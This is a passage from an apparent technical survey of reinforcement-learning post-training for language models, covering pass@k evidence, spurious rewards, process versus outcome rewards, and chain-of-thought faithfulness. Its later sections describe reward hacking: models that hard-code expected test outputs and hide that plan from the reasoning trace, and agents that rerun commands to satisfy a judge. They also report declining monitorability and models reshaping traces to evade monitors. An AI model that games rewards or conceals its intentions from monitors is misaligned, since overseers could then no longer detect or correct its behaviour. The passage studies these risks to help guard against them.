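Lambert calls this the elicitation theory of post-training. He compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. Teams start the season with a new chassis, then make the car much faster by improving the aerodynamics and other systems around it. One of his examples is OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers updated only the post-training, and the model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

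Lambert rejects a stronger version of the elicitation theory, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly selects a format. He also expects the elicitation theory itself to be right only for lighter post-training. By his figures, DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for R1, about 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the base model. Developers have since devoted a larger share of computing power to reinforcement learning, so conclusions from training on R1's scale may not apply to newer models.

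### What a model can do in many attempts

Testing the theory requires a measure of whether a model can solve a problem at all, separate from how often it does. The usual choice is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, its expected value is the average of

$$1-(1-p_i)^k$$

over the problems.

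Suppose model A solves each problem 30% of the time, while model B solves half the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, B leads by 45% to 30%. With two attempts, A is slightly ahead, at 51% to 49.5%. With sixteen, A solves over 99% of the problems and B only 50%.

If A is a base model and B is the same model after training, training has made it more reliable on half the problems and unable to solve the others. B is still better for someone who wants a single answer, but A is better for someone who can easily check many answers, for example by running each program against a set of tests.

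### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence for the elicitation theory comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared open models before and after training with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, the paper used Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models were tested on six sets of problems, with up to 128 attempts at each problem in some sets and up to 1,024 in others, including AIME 2024. The paper also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with images.

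The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base version also solved.

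Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was similar to the probability of the base model's own most likely solutions, which suggests that the base model could have produced the trained model's solutions itself, although this test used only two problems. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that changing a few critical tokens can lead a base model into reasoning it was already capable of. In contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because the traces contained solutions that the base model would not have produced.

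A more controlled experiment from the same paper gave less clear results. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with 256.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 | Omni-MATH, 256 | MATH-500, 1 | MATH-500, 256 |
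|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the model's single-attempt score had more than doubled, while the range of problems it could solve had barely shrunk. When the researchers compared six training algorithms, three of the trained models slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on the Omni-MATH test, and all six did on MATH-500. The general claim that base models do better when the number of attempts, $k$, is large is therefore too strong.

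The range narrowed with further training, even on the training problems. One likely reason is that training can't reinforce a rare solution that doesn't appear in the group, and its updates on easier problems may make that solution rarer. Repetition may also have contributed, since 450 steps at 128 questions per step amount to about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems.

### Lucky answers and longer training

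A large $k$ also gives a model many chances to be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random from that range would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the traces for the problems that the models solved least often. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound trace for 24 of the base model's 25 hardest solved problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning. Among the hardest of the rest, they found sound traces for five of the six base-model cases they could judge and four of the trained model's six. Luck doesn't explain most of the base model's successes on these problems, but the AIME sample is too small to show which model can solve a wider range of problems. The programming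 results are stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident, and the base models caught up with the trained models on those problems too.

Another reply is that the training was too short. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that training can improve performance on synthetic reasoning tasks where the base model is very weak.

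*Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on the same approach, describes how to keep such training going. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on some 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. They kept a small penalty for drifting from a reference model, but periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training, so the penalty no longer held the model close to its starting point. One such reset restored programming scores after a sharp drop.

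Single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains fit either side of the dispute, because a model's single-attempt score can rise without the model becoming able to solve new problems. The starting model had also learned from R1's traces, so it was already more capable than an ordinary base model. The gain on logic puzzles is large enough to suggest a new ability, but part of it may come from learning what each type of puzzle requires, since the training and validation puzzles covered the same 96 types.

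### Rewards that contain no information

If training mostly strengthens existing abilities, even a very poor reward might be enough. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and several replacements for the usual reward. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training. The table gives the gain in percentage points.

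| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the original model's 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the original model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss for each attempt) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The effect depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when the reward favoured wrong answers, while Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse under the uninformative rewards.

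Part of the explanation may be that, before this training, Qwen2.5-Math already wrote about 65% of its solutions partly in Python, although it couldn't run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised their share to over 90%, even with uninformative rewards. A rise from 65% to 90% alone would have lifted the score from 49.4% to 57.6%. That is only about 8 of the 21 points gained from random rewards, so the model must also have improved in some other way.

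A random reward pushes every token up as often as down, so it is strange that it favours any habit. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. The upper limit never restrains a token that is already very likely, but a lower limit of 20% stops an update from pushing its probability from 0.9 to below 0.72. The model therefore drifts towards what it already tends to write.

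Other researchers dispute this. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study that found that the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens and that this can't replace an informative reward.

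*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from uninformative rewards to contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards push the model into retrieving stored answers instead of working them out. Shao and colleagues' results on newer problems fit this explanation. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' training data ended, no reward except the one for correct answers added more than 4.5 points.

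Low starting scores may also make the gains look too large. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and even an irrelevant prompt can raise its score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which are easy to add.

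For studies that use only Qwen models, a higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. Many experiments on tools, planning and truthfulness have used these models. Comparisons between two trained models give stronger evidence than comparisons of one model before and after training. For example, Search-R1's 15.5-point lead over a model trained without search is hard to explain by a habit that any reward would amplify, because both models received the same kind of training. Testing on a second model family also helps. HICRA's bonus for planning phrases raised AIME scores for Qwen models but did little for Llama, while TruthRL's penalty reduced false answers in both.

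### Changing what the model learned first

The pretraining data of released models is mostly secret or too large to search thoroughly, so researchers can't be sure what a base model has seen. One solution is to test versions of the same model from different stages of pretraining. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) did this with OLMo-2, using synthetic grade-school mathematics problems. Rewards for correct answers brought little improvement in versions from early in pretraining, but they did improve later versions. With versions from mid-training, a further stage of pretraining on more selective data, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

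When the researchers trained two versions on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards, the later one still gained more on average, so the difference doesn't come only from later versions writing better solutions to learn from. What a reward can bring out seems to depend on how much the model has already learned in pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues controlled the pretraining completely by training models with 100 million parameters only on generated arithmetic word problems, in which each quantity depends on others. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of operations it required, and pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. To exclude lucky answers, they counted a solution as correct only if every intermediate step was right as well as the answer.

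Reinforcement learning improved the score for single attempts on problems with up to 10 operations but never the score at 128 attempts, the same pattern that Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised the score at 128 attempts by up to 42%, both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too familiar or too far beyond the model's ability. Similarly, Ran-Milo and colleagues found that their models learned almost nothing from the hardest examples alone.

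Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides of the dispute studied different kinds of tasks. Pretraining already covers ordinary mathematics and programming well, so there is little left to discover there, while many of the studies that found new abilities used unusual synthetic tasks.

The second experiment tested how much prior exposure to a subject a model needs before reinforcement learning can help. The models learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo. In another setting, such as teachers in a school, pretraining included at most the simplest problems, with two operations. When these made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to the new setting. At 1%, it worked even for problems with 20 operations. On the harder problems, the models' correct solutions also had structures less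 like those from the first setting, so the models weren't just copying familiar patterns with new nouns.

A third experiment compared rewards with further imitation on problems of 11 to 14 operations, within a fixed computing budget. Giving most of the budget to imitation produced the best single-attempt score on those problems, but giving most of it to reinforcement learning worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Rewards therefore helped the model go beyond its examples in a way that more imitation did not.

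These are tiny models in an artificial world, and whether a longer chain of familiar operations counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. Also, 128 attempts are too few to distinguish an impossible problem from a very difficult one. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 1.3% chance of solving it in 128. If training raises its success rate to 5% per attempt, that chance becomes 99.9%. In one sense the model has only become more reliable, but for practical purposes it can now do something it couldn't do before.

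### Tools, plans and facts

A tool gives the model information or computation it lacks, so the dispute over tools is mostly about the model's skill at using them. A fair test would give the untrained model the same tool, such as a search engine, and hundreds of attempts. It might often find the right searches too, which would mean the reward had only made an existing skill more reliable. The Countdown study found roughly this. Training added only about 3 percentage points to the share of puzzles the model could solve in 16 attempts. Yue and colleagues did not include tools in their mathematics comparisons, and they suggest that extended interaction with an environment could help a model go beyond what its base model can do.

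Zhang and colleagues' results matter most for planning, because a long plan combines many simpler steps. Rewarding the result may teach a model to build longer plans if it already knows the steps and sometimes succeeds at slightly easier tasks. If it doesn't, there are no successes to reinforce, which may be why the small models trained on formal planning problems failed on every problem in unfamiliar domains.

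Another set of planning tasks shows larger differences between models than tests of mathematics and programming usually do. *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on tasks in a simulated role-playing game. To defeat a monster, for example, a model has to calculate which equipment would win, work out the ingredients for each item, and gather them in the right places. It must write the whole plan in advance, and the hardest of the standard tasks take about 660 actions on average. The table gives the success rates of three models with their reasoning mode off and on.

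| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.2% | 44.4% |

Reasoning clearly helps with this kind of planning. Qwen3-8B solved about 7 of the 180 tasks (3.9%) with reasoning and none without it. But this doesn't refute the elicitation theory. The comparison shows what a finished model gains from writing a trace, not what it gained from reinforcement learning, and the success rates don't show what each model could do in hundreds of attempts. Qwen3-8B may also have a low but nonzero success rate without reasoning, which could easily have produced no successes in 180 tasks.

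Facts are different because a model can't derive most of them from other things it knows. If it doesn't know someone's birthday, a group of eight random guesses has about a 2% chance of including the right date. When one is right, GRPO makes the model more likely to give that date again, so it can slowly learn the birthday from the answer key, but it learns nothing about anyone else's. Rewarding answers can make a model better at recalling facts from its pretraining, as it did on Natural Questions and PopQA, but it can't by itself supply a missing fact for a new question. That fact has to come from a tool or from further training on text that contains it.

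## What an outcome reward leaves unchecked in the reasoning

When Zhang and colleagues tested whether their small models had learned anything new, they counted a solution only if every intermediate step was right. An outcome reward, by contrast, gives full credit to a right answer with false or irrelevant steps, as in the Canberra example. It does the same when the steps look sound but the answer came from something else, such as a hint in the prompt that doesn't appear in the trace.

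A careful reader could find a false or irrelevant step in the trace, but an unmentioned hint is harder to catch because it isn't there to read. Researchers call a trace faithful if it includes what led the model to its answer.

### Right answers with wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of process-based and outcome-based supervision. It used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. The most process-based method trained the model to imitate complete human solutions. The most outcome-based method was close to the loop of Zelikman and colleagues, with 96 attempts at each problem. Annotators then checked 200 solutions with right answers from each model for faulty steps.

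At test time, either a majority vote or a reward model's scores determined the final answer from 96 solutions. One kind of reward model was trained on final answers alone and predicted, after each step, whether the solution would end correctly. The other was trained on people's judgements of whether the steps so far were correct. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were wrong, and the percentage of solutions with right answers that contained at least one faulty step.

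| Training | Choice of answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reward for the final answer | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Reward for the final answer | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6 | 12.4 |
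| Reward from the outcome-trained model | Reward model trained on outcomes | 13.8 | 5.5 |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training led to almost the same share of wrong answers, but faulty steps were more common after training on final answers. The size of this difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed about steps. The figures in the first two rows are 4.8% and 7.9% when counting only errors that both annotators marked, and 18.0% and 31.7% when counting errors that either marked.

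In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly calculated six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and got the right answer, 12.

The last row of the table is the most surprising, because replacing the answer check with a reward model cut the share of faulty steps from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though that reward model had learned only from final answers. Its verdicts matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where a wrong process more often leads to a well-rated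 result.

### A better judge of solutions

Step scores had a clearer advantage on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) hired people to label each step of a model's solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. To make the labels more informative, they mostly showed the labellers wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

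A reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps rated 98% each give a score of 0.82. If one step is rated 20% instead, the score drops to 0.17.

This reward model chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the test problems when selecting from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, beating both majority voting and a reward model trained on outcomes. On 234 questions from exams published after the models' pretraining data, it chose a correct answer for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for majority voting. The outcome-trained model did worse than majority voting on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams.

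The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, using the large step-trained model in place of human labellers. Labels for each step again worked best. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from the large model than when they came from checking the final answer, probably because the large model marked down solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers because Uesato's team had far fewer step labels.

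In this experiment, step labels trained a better verifier of finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model learns more when such a verifier supplies the reward.

### Why developers chose outcomes anyway

A program can easily check a final answer, but somebody has to read the steps. Uesato and colleagues put the supervision needed per question at one to four tokens for a final answer and hundreds for a full solution. They recommended outcome feedback wherever the result can be checked reliably and completely, as it can for much of the mathematics and programming used to train R1 and similar models.

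Researchers have found cheaper ways to label steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) contrasts PRM800K with Math-Shepherd, which has the model continue from a step several times and estimates the step's quality from the results. DART's segment values use the same idea. Because these labels come from outcomes, they miss some of the same errors as an outcome reward. A false statement still gets a high score if the model usually recovers from it. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from the proof checker Lean and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary language.

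A learned judge of steps can also fail on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing judges typically don't generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. The model being trained can also learn to exploit such a judge, which is why DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of R1-Zero's training. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise objects that a learned step scorer brings back the weakness that checking outcomes by program had removed. It proposes checking steps by program too, using the declared types of each operation's inputs and outputs. This checks structural requirements thoroughly, but a step with the right types can still be a bad idea.

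### Mixing a judge's score with the outcome

Recent methods try to use step scores only where they add something. In *AWPO*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two scores to train models to call tools. The first, which they call the outcome reward, compares each call with a reference call, much as ToolRL does. For the second, a language model rates the written reasoning between 0 and 1 for coherence, logic, completeness and accuracy.

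For each group of rollouts, AWPO computes one advantage from the first score alone, $A_{\text{out}}$, and one from the sum of the two, $A_{\text{mix}}$. It then blends them:

$$A=(1-w)\,A_{\text{out}}+w\,A_{\text{mix}},\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_{\text{mix}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}+\sigma_{\text{mix}}},$$

where the $\sigma$'s are the standard deviations of the two rewards within the group. The judge therefore counts for more when its ratings spread the rollouts further apart. If $w$ passes a set cap, AWPO assumes that the judge is adding noise and sets $w$ to zero. It also ignores the judge when the calls already get the maximum score, and gives extra weight to questions of medium difficulty.

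If all the calls in a group get the same score, $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ is zero and $w$ is 1, so any cap below 1 switches the judge off for that group. This seems at odds with the paper's stated aim, because the judge could help most in groups where the outcome reward gives no signal.

The table gives the percentage of multi-turn tasks solved on the Berkeley leaderboard by three Qwen3 models.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
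|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| ToolRL (score for calls only) | 15.5 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| AWPO, with the two scores simply added | 15.5 | 48.1 | 38.1 |
| AWPO, without extra weight for medium difficulty | 15.6 | 44.6 | 38.6 |
| AWPO | 18.6 | 52.1 | 40.5 |

The full method did best at every size. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it gained about 4 points compared with no training. Lin and colleagues emphasize its 25% relative gain over ToolRL on that model, but ToolRL had made the model worse. The experiments don't show how much the judge contributed, because none of them removed only the judge. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the weighting by difficulty, which doesn't depend on the judge, mattered more than the blending rule.

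### Formal conditions for each stage of a task

An agent that repairs software may run dozens of commands before a test suite shows whether it succeeded. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) divides such a task into stages and scores each one. The agent first explores the problem and writes a plan. A language model translates the plan into stages with formal conditions for completing each, and assigns every command the agent ran to a stage. Lean or Python code checks the conditions that a program can decide, and a language model judges the rest, so the system as a whole is less certain than the "Lean" in its name suggests.

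Let $\alpha$ be 1 if the task succeeded and −1 if not, and let $\beta$ be 1 if the stage met its conditions and −1 if not. A command in that stage gets the reward

$$r=\alpha+c\,\beta,$$

where $c$ is 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one. Commands in a successful attempt therefore get 1.5 or 0.5, and those in a failed attempt get −0.8 or −1.2. A completed stage can't make a failed attempt score higher than a successful one. A separate check looks for useless commands, such as consecutive repetitions, and lowers their reward to −1 or less. It never adds reward, so the agent gains nothing by trying to satisfy it.

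The stage scores apply only when none of the attempts at a task succeeded or at least 75% did. In these cases most or all attempts have the same outcome, but the stage scores can still separate better attempts from worse ones. For other tasks, the reward is just $\alpha$.

Training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, from 44.0% to 64.2%. The 27-billion-parameter model rose only from 83.0% to 84.2% there, but it improved from 69.6% to 77.3% on a set of terminal tasks. In a shorter comparison on software tasks, ordinary GRPO improved for 15 steps and was back near its starting level by step 20, while Lean4AgenticRL improved for all 30 steps. The two methods also differ in how they compare commands across attempts, so the stage scores may not account for the whole difference in results.

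Wang and colleagues then removed the penalties for useless commands and repeated the 30 steps. The score fell from 56.0% to 49.4%, and repeated commands became 67% more common than in the untrained model. If a stage's conditions called for several attempts at a fix, the agent could satisfy the judge by rerunning the same test several times. It also printed text to the screen and reran commands that only read files. The model had learned to produce what the judge rewarded, as also happened with the judges that score replies against a rubric.

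The planning experiments with ParaAgent and this experiment suggest that step scores help under similar conditions. The task should be long enough that the result alone gives little feedback, a good step should not outweigh a failed result, and a program should do as much of the checking as possible.

### Whether the trace states what drove the answer

A model could copy its answer from a hint and then write a flawless derivation, which would pass any check of individual steps. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful:

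- The model settled on its answer before it began the trace, and the trace is a justification after the fact. Researchers test for this by planting a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it.
- The model needs the extra tokens for its computation, but the words don't describe that computation. Researchers test for this by altering or removing steps to see whether the answer changes.
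- The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see. If so, rewording the trace without changing its apparent meaning should lower accuracy.

Most results come from experiments that plant a cue in the prompt. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) explains that a model's true internal process may be too complex to determine, so researchers instead study one influence they have planted themselves. For instance, a prompt might include a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model then switches from B to C and the professor doesn't appear in its trace, the trace has left out the reason for the switch.

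The best-known study of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites its finding that reasoning models that had used a hint often admitted it in only 1% to 20% of cases. According to Pan and colleagues' summary of the study, faithfulness improved early in outcome-based training, then levelled off well before traces became fully faithful. When training made a model exploit a misleading cue more often, the model did not become more likely to mention the cue, and an outcome reward gives it no incentive to do so.

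Some newer measurements are less favourable to outcome rewards. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether the trace affects the model's answer and whether the trace alone is enough to reach that answer. It finds that training on outcomes can raise accuracy without improving either. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which the same kind of training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. It also cites a survey of 12 open-weight models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on model size.

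*RFEval* (2026) compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in post-training, and also concluded that reinforcement learning can make traces less faithful. It suggests that the reward can produce "reasoning shells", incoherent traces that still end in the right answer. One form of unfaithfulness in its tests is a silent correction, in which the model abandons an error without saying so. This does little harm to someone who only wants the answer, but it means the written steps don't lead to the conclusion.

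These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. A model can mention a planted cue and still write many steps that have no effect on its answer. Pan and colleagues conclude that no current method reliably improves faithfulness on the more comprehensive measures.

### The case for not grading the trace

Traces may often be unfaithful, but many safety researchers advise against rewarding better ones, at least where the grader looks for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a trace may contain things that training discourages in the final output, such as an intention to misbehave. An automated monitor that reads the trace can then have the response blocked or reviewed, but only if the model has not learned to keep such things out of the trace too.

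Penalizing a model for mentioning a cheat in its reasoning could teach it to cheat silently. Suppose a program earns 1 point for passing its tests, and the model sometimes cheats by writing the expected outputs into the code. The developer adds a grader that subtracts 1 point whenever the trace mentions this plan. In a group of eight rollouts, three announce the cheat and carry it out, one cheats without mentioning it, and four make an honest attempt and fail. The silent cheat scores 1, and the other seven rollouts score 0. With GRPO, the silent cheat gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Training then makes silent cheating more common, while the drop in detected cheats looks like progress.

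OpenAI's practice is to hide reasoning traces from the automated graders during reinforcement learning, but it reported that graders had seen them in some of the training of recent models. It presented evidence that this mistake had not made the traces less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

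### Current models are harder to monitor

A reasoning trace can be useful for monitoring without being perfectly faithful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as deception. It found that, on average, models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to reduce monitorability much. But on tasks that the models could manage with less reasoning, traces became shorter during training and monitorability fell. OpenAI later released many of the paper's tests and added results for models back to o1, which makes it easier to follow changes over time.

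OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as quoted by Davies and Bearman. OpenAI also said that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any trace. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though its traces remain legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Researchers also test whether models can deliberately reshape their traces to get past a monitor, and results vary between models.

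Traces can evidently become less informative even when graders don't see them. They are most informative when the model needs them to solve the problem, as with long examples of the chain puzzle. According to press reports, Astra has a "looped" design that lets it do more of its reasoning before writing anything, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The public evidence therefore doesn't show how much of the decline comes from the design and how much from reinforcement learning.

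Independent researchers can't easily check a model's reasoning, because they would need access to the raw traces. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders this access. They also recommend regular reports on how readable and faithful the traces are, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much more it catches by reading the traces than by watching the model's actions alone. They found that no leading developer reports all of these measures, though each is reported by at least one.

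### The case for supervising steps

Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. saw safety as a reason to reward individual steps. People can reward a process that they understand and approve of, whereas an outcome reward favours whatever strategy works, including one that interferes with the feedback. In an example from Uesato et al., an assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when it happens, changing users' later preferences brings the assistant no reward.

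There is also evidence that rewards can improve the trace. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* adds its two measures to the ordinary reward and reports that traces then affect the answer more and support it better. Supervised training on a small set of expert traces also helped. Gui and colleagues found that FaithRL kept its lead over GRPO in well-supported steps on mathematics problems it had not trained on. However, they judged those steps against a reference solution, which measures whether the steps are correct, not whether they affected the answer.

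The disagreement is partly about what the grader checks. A model can pass a check for bad intentions just by not mentioning them, but to pass a check on a calculation it has to write a correct one, which is useful even if the model didn't rely on it. AWPO's judge falls somewhere in between, because coherent and complete reasoning is useful but a model can learn to imitate it. Lin and colleagues report only task scores, which don't show whether that happened.

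Most developers reward some feature of the trace as well as the outcome. DeepSeek gave R1 a bonus for staying in one language, and HICRA gives extra credit to planning phrases. Neither penalizes a model for revealing a bad intention, so neither creates the incentive to hide one that the silent cheat had in the earlier example. Scoring an agent's actions instead of its written reasoning also avoids that incentive. For example, Lean4AgenticRL penalizes a repeated command regardless of how the agent explains it.
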